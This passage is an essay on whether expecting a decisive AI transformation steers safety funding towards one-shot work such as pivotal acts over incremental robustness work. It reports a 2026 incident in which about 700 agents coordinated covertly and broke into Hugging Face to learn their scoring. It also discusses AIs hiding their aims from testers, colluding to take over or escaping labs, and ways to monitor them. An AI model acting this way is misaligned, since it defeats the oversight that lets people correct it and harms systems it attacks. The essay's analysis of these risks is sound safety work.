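# How expecting a decisive transformation shapes which AI safety work gets funded

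## What eschatological framing is and what it might change

AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether by accident or through deliberate misuse. It includes technical research, computer security, law and policy. Charitable foundations, governments and AI companies pay for the work, but none can pay for all of it, so each has to decide what matters most. That decision presumably depends partly on what they expect to happen. Some people in the field expect a single event, the arrival of AI far more capable than any human, to decide humanity's whole future. Others expect a long series of changes, including accidents that people can learn from.

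Eschatology is the branch of religious thought about the end of the world, the final judgement and whatever comes after. Eschatological framing means seeing the present as leading up to one decisive event that will bring utopia or catastrophe and settle everything after it. A person can see AI this way without being religious. The question is whether this view changes how funders spend their money.

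### The religious pattern

Millennialism, a form of eschatology, takes its name from the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation, though scholars now use the word for movements in many religions. Norman Cohn, a historian who studied revolutionary sects in medieval Europe, listed five features of the salvation that such movements expect. The historian of religions Catherine Wessinger (2005) quotes his list in *New Religious Movements*. The salvation is collective, because the faithful enjoy it together, and terrestrial, because it happens on this earth. It is imminent, which for Cohn meant "both soon and suddenly". It is total, because it makes life perfect rather than just better. It is miraculous, because supernatural agents bring it about or help to.

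Wessinger loosens two of these. She allows a heavenly salvation as well as an earthly one, because the members of Heaven's Gate, who killed themselves near San Diego in 1997, expected to leave their bodies for a spacecraft rather than be saved on earth. She also requires only "superhuman" agencies, with or without a miracle, because believers in rescue by extraterrestrials often suppose that it will happen according to natural laws. This second change makes the definition much easier to apply to a machine.

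Wessinger also distinguishes catastrophic from progressive millennialism, which bears directly on funding. Catastrophic millennialists think the world is so corrupt that violence must destroy the old order before the new one can begin. Progressive millennialists think that things are improving and that people can bring about salvation themselves by following a divine or superhuman plan. One of Wessinger's examples is the Protestant Social Gospel movement, whose followers looked forward to God's kingdom on earth and did social work in the meantime, so people who expect a total transformation can still work on small improvements. Groups can also change their outlook. The Holy Order of MANS, which began among Californian hippies in the 1960s, started out hopeful and grew more catastrophic as it met opposition.

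Avertive apocalypticism, another variant in Wessinger's account, is closer to the AI case. In it, a prophet foretells destruction but says people can avert it if they act in time. Anyone who raises money to prevent an AI disaster has to make a similar claim, since nobody would pay to prevent a disaster they thought inevitable.

### How scholars came to apply it to AI

In *Apocalyptic AI*, Robert Geraci (2008), a scholar of religion, found three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought in popular science writing about robots and AI: alienation within the world, longing for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of human beings into purified bodies fit to live there. Geraci (2010) explained in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* that the main texts were books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Both see the body as the trouble with the world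 because it learns slowly, forgets and dies. Their new world is virtual, and people enter it by copying their minds into machines. They rely on evolution and the exponential growth of computing power to bring this about, rather than on God as the ancient writers did.

In the later article, Geraci also argued that if hidden theology drives public discussion of robots, then the public accepts particular reasons for funding robotics, whether or not the predictions are accurate. Geraci was writing about funding for building robots, however, and granted that most Western robotics research does not depend on religious promises; designing a firefighting robot, for example, has little to do with faith in mind uploading.

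Moravec and Kurzweil were optimists, but *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026), an essay for the Social Science Research Council, applies the pattern to people who fear AI. It describes a story in six stages: a spoiled world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a moment when humanity's survival is at stake, a rescue, and utopia. In the AI version, the trials are lost jobs and social upheaval, and the threat is a superintelligence that does not share human values. The rescuer is the researcher who solves alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals that people intend. A funder who believed this story would favor that researcher over an office that collects accident reports.

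Some secular expectations of this kind are less dramatic. CDAMM's dictionary entry *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism* covers people who hope for a golden age built gradually and people who fear extinction, but also more moderate forecasts that technology will improve the quality of life. Critics still disagree about how much the religious echo matters. The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026) noted that the religion-like tone of AI announcements has made AI's critics suspicious, and the introduction to a forum in the same publication complained that the image of a coming "robot God" draws attention away from the growing power of corporations. Whether money follows that attention is a separate question.

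### Why a resemblance does not settle the forecast

Thelot concludes from these parallels that policymakers need not worry much about AI warnings, which are interesting mainly for the ancient fears behind them. This does not follow. A hydrologist who forecasts a flood may be right even though many peoples have told stories of a great flood, because the forecast depends on rainfall and river levels. Thelot can also point to a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted apocalypses, and so many failures are a fair reason to ask the next forecaster for evidence. But most of the predictions on the list come from religious traditions, so they are weak evidence about forecasts made on other grounds, and if a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it.

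The resemblance may still be a sign of bias in the forecaster. *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats* (Hughes, 2008) argues that millennial habits of mind bias how people judge catastrophic risks and what to do about them. According to the chapter's abstract, people overestimate or underestimate the danger, and they become fatalistic or choose unsuitable remedies. Hughes thought that people who know about these biases can separate them from a grounded estimate of the risk.

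The historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan took the separation further in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, a February 2024 essay in the magazine Noema. He finds more religion in the AI debate than most critics do. For example, late medieval theologians distinguished what God could do with unlimited power from what God actually does, and Moynihan sees the same distinction in talk of unaligned and aligned superintelligence. He answers the charge that the debate is secretly religious by drawing on an old German dispute. Karl Löwith argued in 1949 that the modern idea of progress was illegitimate because it was a secular form of Christian eschatology. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that people came to believe in progress because the apocalypse kept failing to arrive and they had to make their own history. Christianity had taught them to expect an answer about where history was going, so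 they stretched the sound idea of progress until it seemed to give one.

Moynihan suspects that something similar is happening to the idea of existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Extinction differs from an apocalypse because it leaves a universe with no moral beings in it, rather than completing the universe's moral order. Moynihan thinks it is reasonable to fear that AI could cause extinction, but distrusts the added hope that an aligned AI will supply a final, perfect answer to history that somebody must lock in without delay. That hope makes the stakes feel overwhelming and tempts people to be rash. Moynihan would prefer to make the world "survivable rather than solved". This is close to funding advice, but the essay contains no evidence about what anyone actually funds.

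### Vast, near and abrupt

Cohn uses "imminent" to mean that the end will come both soon and suddenly, and "total" to mean that it will change everything. People who talk about AI often fail to separate these three beliefs, though each has its own vocabulary. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Timelines are estimates of how long it will take to arrive. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A takeoff is continuous if capabilities pass through every intermediate level and discontinuous if they skip some. A continuous takeoff can still be fast, just as a car that reaches 100 kilometres an hour in three seconds passes through every speed on the way.

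Suppose three colleagues have different expectations of AI. Ana thinks it will change the world as much as steam power did, but gradually, over the next two hundred years. Ben thinks that within two years it will answer most customer-service calls, but that firms will adopt it bit by bit and little else will change. Carla thinks that one night late in the century, weather programs will go from making reliable ten-day forecasts to making reliable thirty-day ones, which will help farmers. The change Ana expects is vast but neither near nor abrupt, while Ben's is only near and Carla's is only abrupt.

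Real people divide in similar ways. In 2008 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum ran a special report on the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence rapidly surpasses human intelligence. Geraci noted that most of the contributors agreed with Kurzweil that a computer could in principle equal the human brain, but nearly all of them thought this was centuries away. That estimate now looks wrong, but it was a coherent view to hold.

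The three beliefs support different funding decisions. A funder who thinks the change is near has a reason to spend soon, on anything that can be ready in time. A funder who thinks it will be abrupt has a reason to doubt that people will learn much from early failures. An AI, or a group of AIs, might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a position from which it could disempower humanity if it tried. Safety researchers use the term "first critical try" for the first occasion on which nobody could recover from an alignment failure. The less warning there is before that occasion, the more important it seems to have a complete solution ready. Believing that the change will be vast raises the stakes but doesn't settle how quickly to spend or on what.

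### Two kinds of work

A one-shot intervention is work whose value depends on a single decisive success. Examples would be a complete solution to alignment that still holds when the AI is much cleverer than its designers, or a worldwide halt to building such systems. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) describe the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established organisation that warns of extinction from AI. They say it calls for an international effort to halt or strictly regulate development and repeatedly uses the image of an "off switch". Some writers go further and look for a pivotal act, a single action that would decisively improve humanity's long-run prospects.

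Incremental robustness work brings benefits that add up in small steps. For example, evaluators test models for dangerous abilities before release, security staff protect a model's files from theft, and companies report accidents so that their competitors can avoid them. Part of this work is building resilience, which is society's capacity to absorb failures and recover from them. A hospital has some resilience if it can run on paper for a week when its software breaks down.

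A rough way to tell the two apart is to ask how useful partial success would be. If half the AI companies report their accidents, everyone learns something, but if half the world's governments agree to a halt, the agreement may achieve very little because developers may move to countries that didn't sign.

The test does not sort everything. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what is going on inside a model, already helps find particular faults, and for that purpose a partial understanding is better than none. But some researchers pursue it in the hope of one day understanding a model's goals so completely that they could certify it as safe, and for that purpose a partial understanding is not worth much. A project's class depends on the organisation's theory of change, meaning how it expects the work to lead to the result it wants, so sorting grants by subject alone will misclassify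 some of them.

### The hypothesis, and how it could fail

The hypothesis is that adopting an eschatological framing of AI causes a funder to put a larger share of its safety money into one-shot interventions, and a smaller share into incremental robustness work, than it otherwise would. The reasoning is that if one event settles everything, an improvement that does not change the event's outcome is useful only until the event happens. The hypothesis concerns shares because alarm about AI may also bring new donors into the field, so incremental work could receive more money than before even as its share falls.

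Expecting a decisive event could also give funders reason to spend more on testing, security and monitoring, because this work may be what makes the event turn out well. Followers of the Social Gospel reasoned in roughly this way.

Good evidence for the hypothesis would be a funder that changed its view of the future and then moved its grants towards one-shot work, while similar funders with steady views did not change their grants. An experiment would provide better evidence. A researcher could give all participants the same facts about AI risk, present them to half as the approach of a final reckoning, and compare how the two halves divide a budget. The hypothesis would be weaker if funders who firmly expect a decisive event still spent most of their money on testing and security, or if funders' beliefs shifted widely while their grants stayed the same.

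A rival explanation, that belief in an abrupt takeoff alone explains what gets funded, is harder to rule out. Two funders might agree on how fast takeoff will be, while only one sees it as the event that settles history. If they fund the same things, the framing adds nothing, and a practical judgement about whether anybody gets a second chance explains their choices.

The influence may also run the other way, with people's dispositions shaping what they expect. In *Apocalypse!*, a PBS Frontline roundtable, Wessinger suggested that pessimists lean towards catastrophic beliefs and optimists towards progressive ones. The political scientist Michael Barkun agreed, but wondered whether a society saturated with catastrophic themes might also make its people fatalistic. An institute staffed by mathematicians might likewise prefer complete solutions from the start, and only later come to expect an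 event that would justify them.

Researchers need to observe a funder's rhetoric, beliefs and grants separately. Oldenburg and Papyshev study rhetoric. They compare three manifesto-like texts, from MIRI, the investor Marc Andreessen and DAIR, an institute concerned with the present harms of AI, and examine what future each text describes and how much room it leaves for human choice. They also write that predictions of doom shape funding in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money. They cite earlier literature for this claim, which three manifestos could not establish. People write manifestos to persuade, and a funder's rhetoric may not match its beliefs or its grants. A charity may use apocalyptic language to attract donors and then pay for routine testing, while a foundation that privately expects the end may avoid the subject for fear of sounding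 odd. Grants also depend on who applies and what the law allows, so a researcher who infers beliefs from grants and then uses those beliefs to explain the grants is reasoning in a circle.

Geraci's best example of influence on public money lacks evidence of what the funders believed. When the US Congress was considering a national nanotechnology programme, it invited Kurzweil to speak in favour, and he told the members that humans are the species that seeks to extend its own horizons. Congress later doubled its spending on nanotechnology research, which Geraci credits to the advocacy of Kurzweil and others. The speech and the spending are on record, but the members may have voted for the programme only to create jobs.

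## The argument from takeoff: whether there is time to learn from failures

Expecting an abrupt takeoff with no second chance is enough reason for a funder to prefer one-shot work, even if they don't believe that AI will bring history to an end. That expectation is a belief about how engineers learn from mistakes, and evidence about AI progress can count for or against it.

### Why an abrupt takeoff favours one-shot work

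Engineers have often made dangerous machines safer by studying the ones that failed. The argument for one-shot work is that AI will not allow this:

1. At some point a developer builds an AI with a decisive strategic advantage.
2. If takeoff is abrupt, the AIs that came shortly before it were much too weak to take over. Their failures were minor and taught developers little about what the powerful AI would do.
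3. Since nothing alarming had happened, few outsiders had begun to work on the problem. Most of the research came from people who already feared a catastrophe.
4. Everyone's survival now depends on what the powerful AI chooses to do. If its goals are wrong, nobody can switch it off and try again.
5. Donors who want to prevent this should therefore pay for a solution that works the first time, or for a way to stop anyone building such an AI.

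The best-known defender of this argument is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI. His 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* lists reasons to expect that the first very powerful AI will kill everyone. One of the first is that researchers must get alignment right on the first critical try. The essay argues that they will not get the unlimited retries that make other hard problems solvable, not that alignment is impossible in principle. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case again in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test," they write, in a line Clara Collier quotes in *More Was Possible*, her September 2025 review for the magazine Asterisk.

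Their policy follows from the forecast. According to Collier, they want to make it illegal to own more than eight of 2024's most powerful AI chips without international monitoring, whereas developers use tens of thousands for a single large training run. Others who accept the argument have looked for a pivotal act instead.

Needing to succeed the first time isn't frightening in itself, though. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* that anyone who sips from a new bottle of water is making a critical try, because if the water were poisoned, the drinker would not live to learn from the mistake. People don't worry about this because poison is so unlikely. People also sometimes manage very difficult things at the first attempt. Carlsmith's example is the Moon landing, and he thinks people generally succeed in such cases by practising in conditions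 close enough to the real ones, but where failure does less harm. In May 1969, two months before Apollo 11 landed, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lunar module down to about 15 kilometres above the Moon and returned home.

So the argument also depends on the premise that nobody can rehearse for a powerful AI in this way. An abrupt takeoff is one reason to believe this, since there would be nothing similar enough to practise on. Another is that an AI might try to hide its aims from the people testing it, which could happen at any speed of takeoff. If rehearsal is possible, a funder who fears failing on the first critical try has a strong reason to pay for better tests, and testing is incremental work.

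### What changes if takeoff is gradual

In a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*, the researcher Paul Christiano gave the gradual view its best-known definition, that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Even this would be very fast, since an economy that grows by 3 per cent a year takes more than twenty years to double. Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one, which will already be worth a great deal of money. On this view, AI would transform the economy before it could take over the world. OpenAI, which once expected a single leap, has also moved towards the gradual view.

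In a gradual takeoff, many alignment problems appear early, in everyday products, so companies have commercial reasons to work on them. Collier gives the example of "Sydney", the persona of a Microsoft chatbot that became notorious in 2023 for a jealous outburst at a journalist. Customers dislike being threatened, so companies had reason to fix such behavior without charitable grants. By September 2025, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users and open hostility of this kind was extremely rare.

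A gradual takeoff makes incremental safety work more useful but leaves less of it for donors to do, because companies will probably do some of it themselves. For instance, safety researchers have proposed using AI systems to help people check the answers of other AI systems. A company that already uses AI to answer questions will probably think of this itself, at least in a simple form, so a donor who funds the simple form may be paying for work that would have happened anyway. The money is better spent anticipating problems that companies will neglect or notice too late, which requires guessing what will be obvious to whom, and when.

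Some researchers doubt that gradual progress would make the danger much more obvious, because companies fix the faults that customers can see. If people complain that a social network shows them too much clickbait, the company may change how it ranks posts, but people who enjoy reading only what they agree with will not complain about that. Training a chatbot on people's approval rewards answers that look right, which can remove the visible faults and leave hidden ones. A company might also patch a thousand separate faults in a self-driving car without learning anything that applies to a more general AI.

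Fundamental research may also be worth starting early, even if most of the workforce will arrive later, because some ideas take years to develop and years more to gain acceptance, and hiring more people does little to speed this up. A gradual takeoff would still provide better material to study than an abrupt one, so these objections don't restore the original argument. But they give funders who expect a gradual takeoff a reason not to leave the hardest theoretical problems to industry.

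### Four ways to reach a first critical try

Carlsmith ties the first critical try to when AIs gain a decisive strategic advantage, because from then on people are relying on what the AIs want rather than on what the AIs can do. He distinguishes four kinds of advantage, some easier to prevent than others.

An AI has a *unilateral* advantage if it could take over alone. Carlsmith thinks people may be able to prevent such an advantage, and should try, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single AI. This will be difficult if one AI can rapidly copy or improve itself, or starts far ahead of the others. This approach requires keeping power widely distributed, including the power that AI provides, and continuing to improve defences such as computer security.

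A group of AIs has a *coordination* advantage if its members could take over together and are able to organise the attempt. Preventing this is harder, because the obvious way to restrain one powerful AI is to use others against it. A bank might need a superintelligent security system to keep out a superintelligent hacker, but the two could join forces. Carlsmith suggests relying less on AI agents for defence and more on people, AI tools that do not pursue goals, and other technology whose workings people can verify. He also suggests preventing AIs from communicating unobserved, and thinks researchers have neglected how AIs might coordinate. But he doubts that such barriers would hold against highly superintelligent AIs, and he expects some group of AIs to gain a coordination advantage eventually if development continues unabated.

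AIs have a *short-term correlation* advantage if humanity could not recover from a number of them each trying to seize power within a short period, without any agreement between them. A war might give them all an opportunity at once, or one AI's open rebellion might encourage the rest. Carlsmith considers this even harder to avoid, because blocking the AIs' communications would not be enough to prevent it. His examples suggest work on resilience, so that a crisis gives AIs fewer opportunities. Presumably it would also help not to run every important service on copies of the same model, which might all respond to an opportunity in the same way.

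In a *long-term correlation* advantage, the separate grabs for power can be much further apart in time. Suppose that an AI escapes from a laboratory and copies itself onto servers in one country, and six months later a different AI does the same in another. If nobody contains such escapes, people could gradually lose control altogether. But six months may be long enough to deal with one escaped AI before the next one starts, so this kind of loss of control is easier to avoid than the short-term version. The natural remedies are monitoring, incident reporting and a well-practised emergency response.

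Nearly all of this is incremental robustness work, although its purpose is to prevent a decisive event. A funder could accept that a single failure might be the last one and still spend most of its money on security and monitoring. One-shot work matters most where prevention fails. If a group of AIs could take over whenever it chose, only the AIs' goals would protect people, and a partly successful alignment method might not be good enough. Carlsmith notes that a developer who got through one critical try might then build a stronger AI and face another, possibly without knowing it.

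### Whether the argument needs a discontinuity

Collier's review started a dispute about how much of the book's case depends on an abrupt takeoff. She complains that Yudkowsky and Soares give fast takeoff two sentences in their introduction and never defend it, though she thinks their argument needs it. If AIs improve continuously, even fairly fast, she thinks today's systems will resemble later ones enough for people to learn from them, and humanity will get more than one chance. She also recalls Yudkowsky's old prediction that AIs would spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein, a range where they have in fact spent plenty of time.

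Collier herself worries about superintelligent AI, but she argues that slightly different stories about a takeover lead to substantially different research and policy. The chip limits make sense if the danger is a single AI that no other system can monitor or counter, but much less sense if several competing AIs become gradually more capable over some years, with many chances to catch them misbehaving.

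Yudkowsky responded to an earlier version of the review by denying that the arguments depend on fast takeoff. Readers on the forum LessWrong took the same line. In the forum's discussion of *More Was Possible*, one of them pointed out that Sable, the AI in the book's fictional takeover, considers improving itself explosively and decides that it can't yet, because it hasn't solved its own alignment problem. Another quoted the book's online supplement, which plays down the importance of thresholds. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a longer reply whose title uses the book's initials, agreed with Collier that details matter but found her review disappointing. Collier gave some ground in a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*. She accepted that her wording about an intelligence explosion had been too extreme, but maintained that the book's story still requires "a pretty radical discontinuity between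 the first AGI and previous systems". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.)

The two sides are partly talking about different things. A chess program that improves by a few rating points a month must still have a first win against the world champion, but the champion will probably have played some close games beforehand and can see the defeat coming. That warning disappears if the program loses on purpose until it can reliably win. Similarly, an AI that wanted power might behave well for as long as rebellion would fail, and its behavior could then change abruptly even though its abilities had grown smoothly.

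The book's argument depends on a break of that kind, or some other reason why lessons from weaker AIs would stop applying, but it doesn't require a leap in ability. Still, Collier is right that readers deserve an argument for the break, and continuous progress would at least let researchers look for signs of it in a series of increasingly capable models.

### Continuous but too fast

Continuity also helps only if people can learn quickly enough. After a serious failure, somebody has to notice it, work out the cause, find a remedy and persuade other developers to adopt it. Suppose this takes six months. A ten-year takeoff allows twenty such rounds, and a one-year takeoff allows two. A three-month takeoff ends before anyone completes the first, even if AI passes through every intermediate level.

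AI could shorten its own takeoff by helping to build its successors. Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) divides this feedback loop into three stages. More capable AI supplies more research labour. That labour adds to the total research effort, though it may add little if researchers lack the chips to run their experiments. The greater effort then produces more capable AI. The important question is whether the loop is strong enough to keep progress accelerating even when the supply of computing power stays the same.

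Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the first generation of AI takes 12 months to build and each generation cuts the time needed for the next by a third. The later generations take 8, 5.3, 3.6, 2.4 months and so on, so the total can never exceed 12 ÷ (1 − ⅔) = 36 months. A shortage of chips would break this pattern long before that limit, but learning from failures would become difficult early on. If a six-month investigation started when work began on the fourth generation, the fifth would be finished before the investigators reported.

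AI might speed up the learning as well. If it were as good at alignment research as at improving its own abilities, a month of takeoff could contain years of safety work. But some steps would still happen at a human pace, because regulators have to hear from the public and hospitals have to test new software before relying on it. A funder who expects a continuous but fast takeoff therefore has reason to pay now for things people will not have time to build later, such as monitoring systems and emergency plans. The funder might also pay for work towards a halt, which would give everyone longer to learn.

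### What recent measurements imply

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the highest score had risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best models without this ability had improved by only 6 points a year. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted various curves to four measures of capability, checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the measures.

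That is evidence of speed rather than of discontinuity. The first four reasoning models to set a record on the index came out over seven months, with successive gains of about 6, 2 and 2 points. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record and higher than the trend predicted, although Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cautioned that this was "just one data point". A smooth index is only moderate evidence of smooth progress, because the size of a point depends on the statistical model behind the index, and a score that combines many tests can hide a sudden jump in a single ability.

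Another measure, pretraining loss, shows a much sharper change. Developers first train a model to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen before. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, covering 13 models tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026. After a break in the trend in February, it fell by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

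The loss still passed through intermediate values, but important abilities may not arrive evenly as it falls. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). At about 0.76 a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.7. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's response that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A developer could therefore watch the loss fall continuously and still not know what the next model would be able to do, including whether it would have the last ability an AI needed for a takeover.

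The sudden steepening may have a fairly ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and benefited from two years of accumulated research at once. Consistent with this, Mowshowitz finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. If gw is right, the pace of 2026 may not last. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small.

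Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. It leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which it learns to solve problems and write code, as Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models with roughly the same loss but different capability scores, 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3. The break of 2026 also doesn't appear in the Epoch index or in METR's own index. METR's researchers have hypothesized that this is because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll.

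Pachocki wants to use limits on loss to create time for learning. As Kaplan describes the proposal, companies would agree on a series of these limits, and each company would promise not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached some milestone. The halt would then happen in stages, and completing even one stage might be useful. Lorica reports Anthropic's worry that companies would respond by getting more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

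The future pace of AI progress depends heavily on how much AI already contributes to AI research, which METR examined in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's main estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the increase. Outsiders cannot fully check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

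The estimate persuaded some forecasters to expect transformative AI much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, they now expect AI to become so good at research in 2027 that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. Previously, the most bullish of them gave this a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029.

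Davidson regards METR's findings as strong evidence for shorter timelines but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion, in which progress would keep accelerating. The pace of progress at Anthropic roughly doubled although training compute grew no faster, so extra research labour evidently helps. But a shortage of chips could still stop the acceleration once progress reaches several times today's pace. Davidson concludes that whether an intelligence explosion happens "could still go either way".

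*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist began in 2024, gives a more sceptical reading. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and nostalgebraist suspects the cause in both cases was training reasoning models, which affected Anthropic later. If so, Anthropic's acceleration need not be the start of a feedback loop. Progress is now fast on either reading, but only a feedback loop would keep shortening the time available to learn from each failure.

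### A failure that people could study

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Roughly 700 agents took part over several days. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but they coordinated on an unauthorised message board. The argument for one-shot work predicts that failures before the decisive one will be too minor to teach much, but this one came before any decisive failure and was not minor. Afterwards, two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI finding out what had happened. They published their account on August 26 as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

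Their findings bear directly on Carlsmith's coordination advantage. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that the agents worked together to pursue goals that none of them could have achieved alone. Carlsmith had suggested keeping AIs from communicating unobserved, and in this incident a company tried to isolate its agents and failed. Developers now have a concrete reason to test whether their barriers work, and funders can pay for those tests without waiting for a complete theory of alignment.

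The break-in is weaker evidence about an AI that wants to take over. According to METR, the agents seem to have broken in mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring them. An AI waiting for a chance to take over would have avoided such a conspicuous attack, so catching these agents does not show that people would catch that kind of AI.

The investigation was also quick enough to be useful. At 14 points a year, the highest score on the Epoch index rises by only one or two points between a July break-in and a report in late August, so other developers could read about agents similar to their own. At ten times that pace, it would rise by ten to twenty points over the same period, which approaches the difference between GPT-4o and o3.

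## One decisive act or many smaller ones

Almost anyone who applies for an AI safety grant can explain how their project might help prevent a catastrophe, so funders need a way to choose between projects. Researchers around MIRI have proposed asking whether the work could lead to a pivotal act. Their critics would rather fund many smaller improvements, and some of these critics also think AI could cause human extinction.

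### The filter and what it excludes

Yudkowsky published background reading on alignment on a website called Arbital. Its page *Pivotal act* defines pivotal acts as actions that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". By late 2021, according to the page, researchers were using the term for events that secure a win or drastically raise the probability of one. Curing cancer or making a billion dollars on the stock market doesn't qualify, because the alignment problem would remain.

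One event that might count as a decisive act involves an AI specialized in building microscopic machines. Its operators use it to scan the brains of fifty researchers and run them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. In one ordinary week, the researchers would have about 190 years to work on alignment. They might still fail, but they would no longer be rushing to keep up with everyone else.

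The page calls "pivotal act" a guarded term, meaning people should resist stretching it, and uses the term "AI safety" to show why. Suppose a funder who fears that advanced AI could wipe out humanity starts offering grants for "AI safety". It is very hard to make an AI safe when it is cleverer than its designers, so applicants are tempted to propose papers they know they can finish, such as one on driverless vehicles putting truckers out of work or one on liability when a factory machine crushes a worker. If the funder points out that neither problem could end humanity, an applicant can reply that unemployment might slow economic growth, that slow growth might make countries more hostile to each other, and that hostile countries would find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. This is all possible, but a funder who set out to prevent extinction is now paying for labour economics.

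The page warns that strained arguments of this kind often include a step where the project contributes to "a large pool of goodness" that has many other inputs. World economic growth and progress in mathematics are such pools, and one more contribution barely changes them. The fifty researchers are different because nobody would be running at that speed without the AI.

The page also compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck that contains a few aces, which stand for superintelligences. A red ace is a good outcome and a black ace is a catastrophe, and the dealing normally continues until an ace turns up. Most other cards are things like chess programs and voice assistants. Adding or removing one makes no important difference, and neither does dealing one per cent more slowly. A joker that kept all aces from ever appearing would matter enormously, though it might not be good. A card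 that raised the proportion of red aces from 10 to 90 per cent would be pivotal, while one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent would be "highly desirable, but not pivotal".

### When small gains are worth more

The filter is good at rejecting work whose value depends on a long chain of uncertain steps. If each of the three links in the trucking argument has a one-in-ten chance of holding, the whole chain has a one-in-a-thousand chance, and the paper would still have to change what happens to truckers. The filter also keeps donors from funding work that would happen anyway, such as economists' research on unemployment. And some small gains add up to nothing unless the whole job is finished, as with a bridge that spans only part of a river.

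The filter can exclude valuable work, such as the card that moves the odds of survival from 50 to 51 per cent. With about eight billion people alive, that one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation, before counting anyone born later. If the gains add up, ten such cards would bring the odds to 60 per cent. None of the ten would pass the filter, but a proposal with a one-in-twenty chance of raising the odds from 50 to 90 per cent would, even though it adds only two points on average.

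Part of the trouble is that the filter tests for size and directness together. Suppose a flaw in some widely used data-centre software would let a rogue AI copy itself onto other machines. Nobody else is working on the flaw, and fixing it would cost a million dollars. The fix might improve humanity's odds by much less than a percentage point, but the path from the grant to the benefit is short, and the benefit isn't diluted in a large pool. This project isn't pivotal either, but the arguments against the trucking paper don't apply to it.

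Whether a contribution looks small also depends on how much of the total work a funder can pay for. Vaccination eradicated smallpox, even though a single dose made almost no difference to the disease, so a foundation considering a national campaign needed to judge the effect of all the doses together. A donor with $50,000 and a foundation with $500 million can reasonably reach different conclusions about the same kind of work.

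The filter is more defensible as advice on where to look. The Arbital page suggests that people often neglect hugely important problems because they find them frightening, and turn to work they know they can finish. Searching for large effects may correct for this. The page also says that nobody would need the filter if they could reliably quantify what each project achieves. So anyone confident that a project would raise the odds by one percentage point already has a better way to judge it, and shouldn't reject it for failing to be pivotal.

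### One team or many institutions

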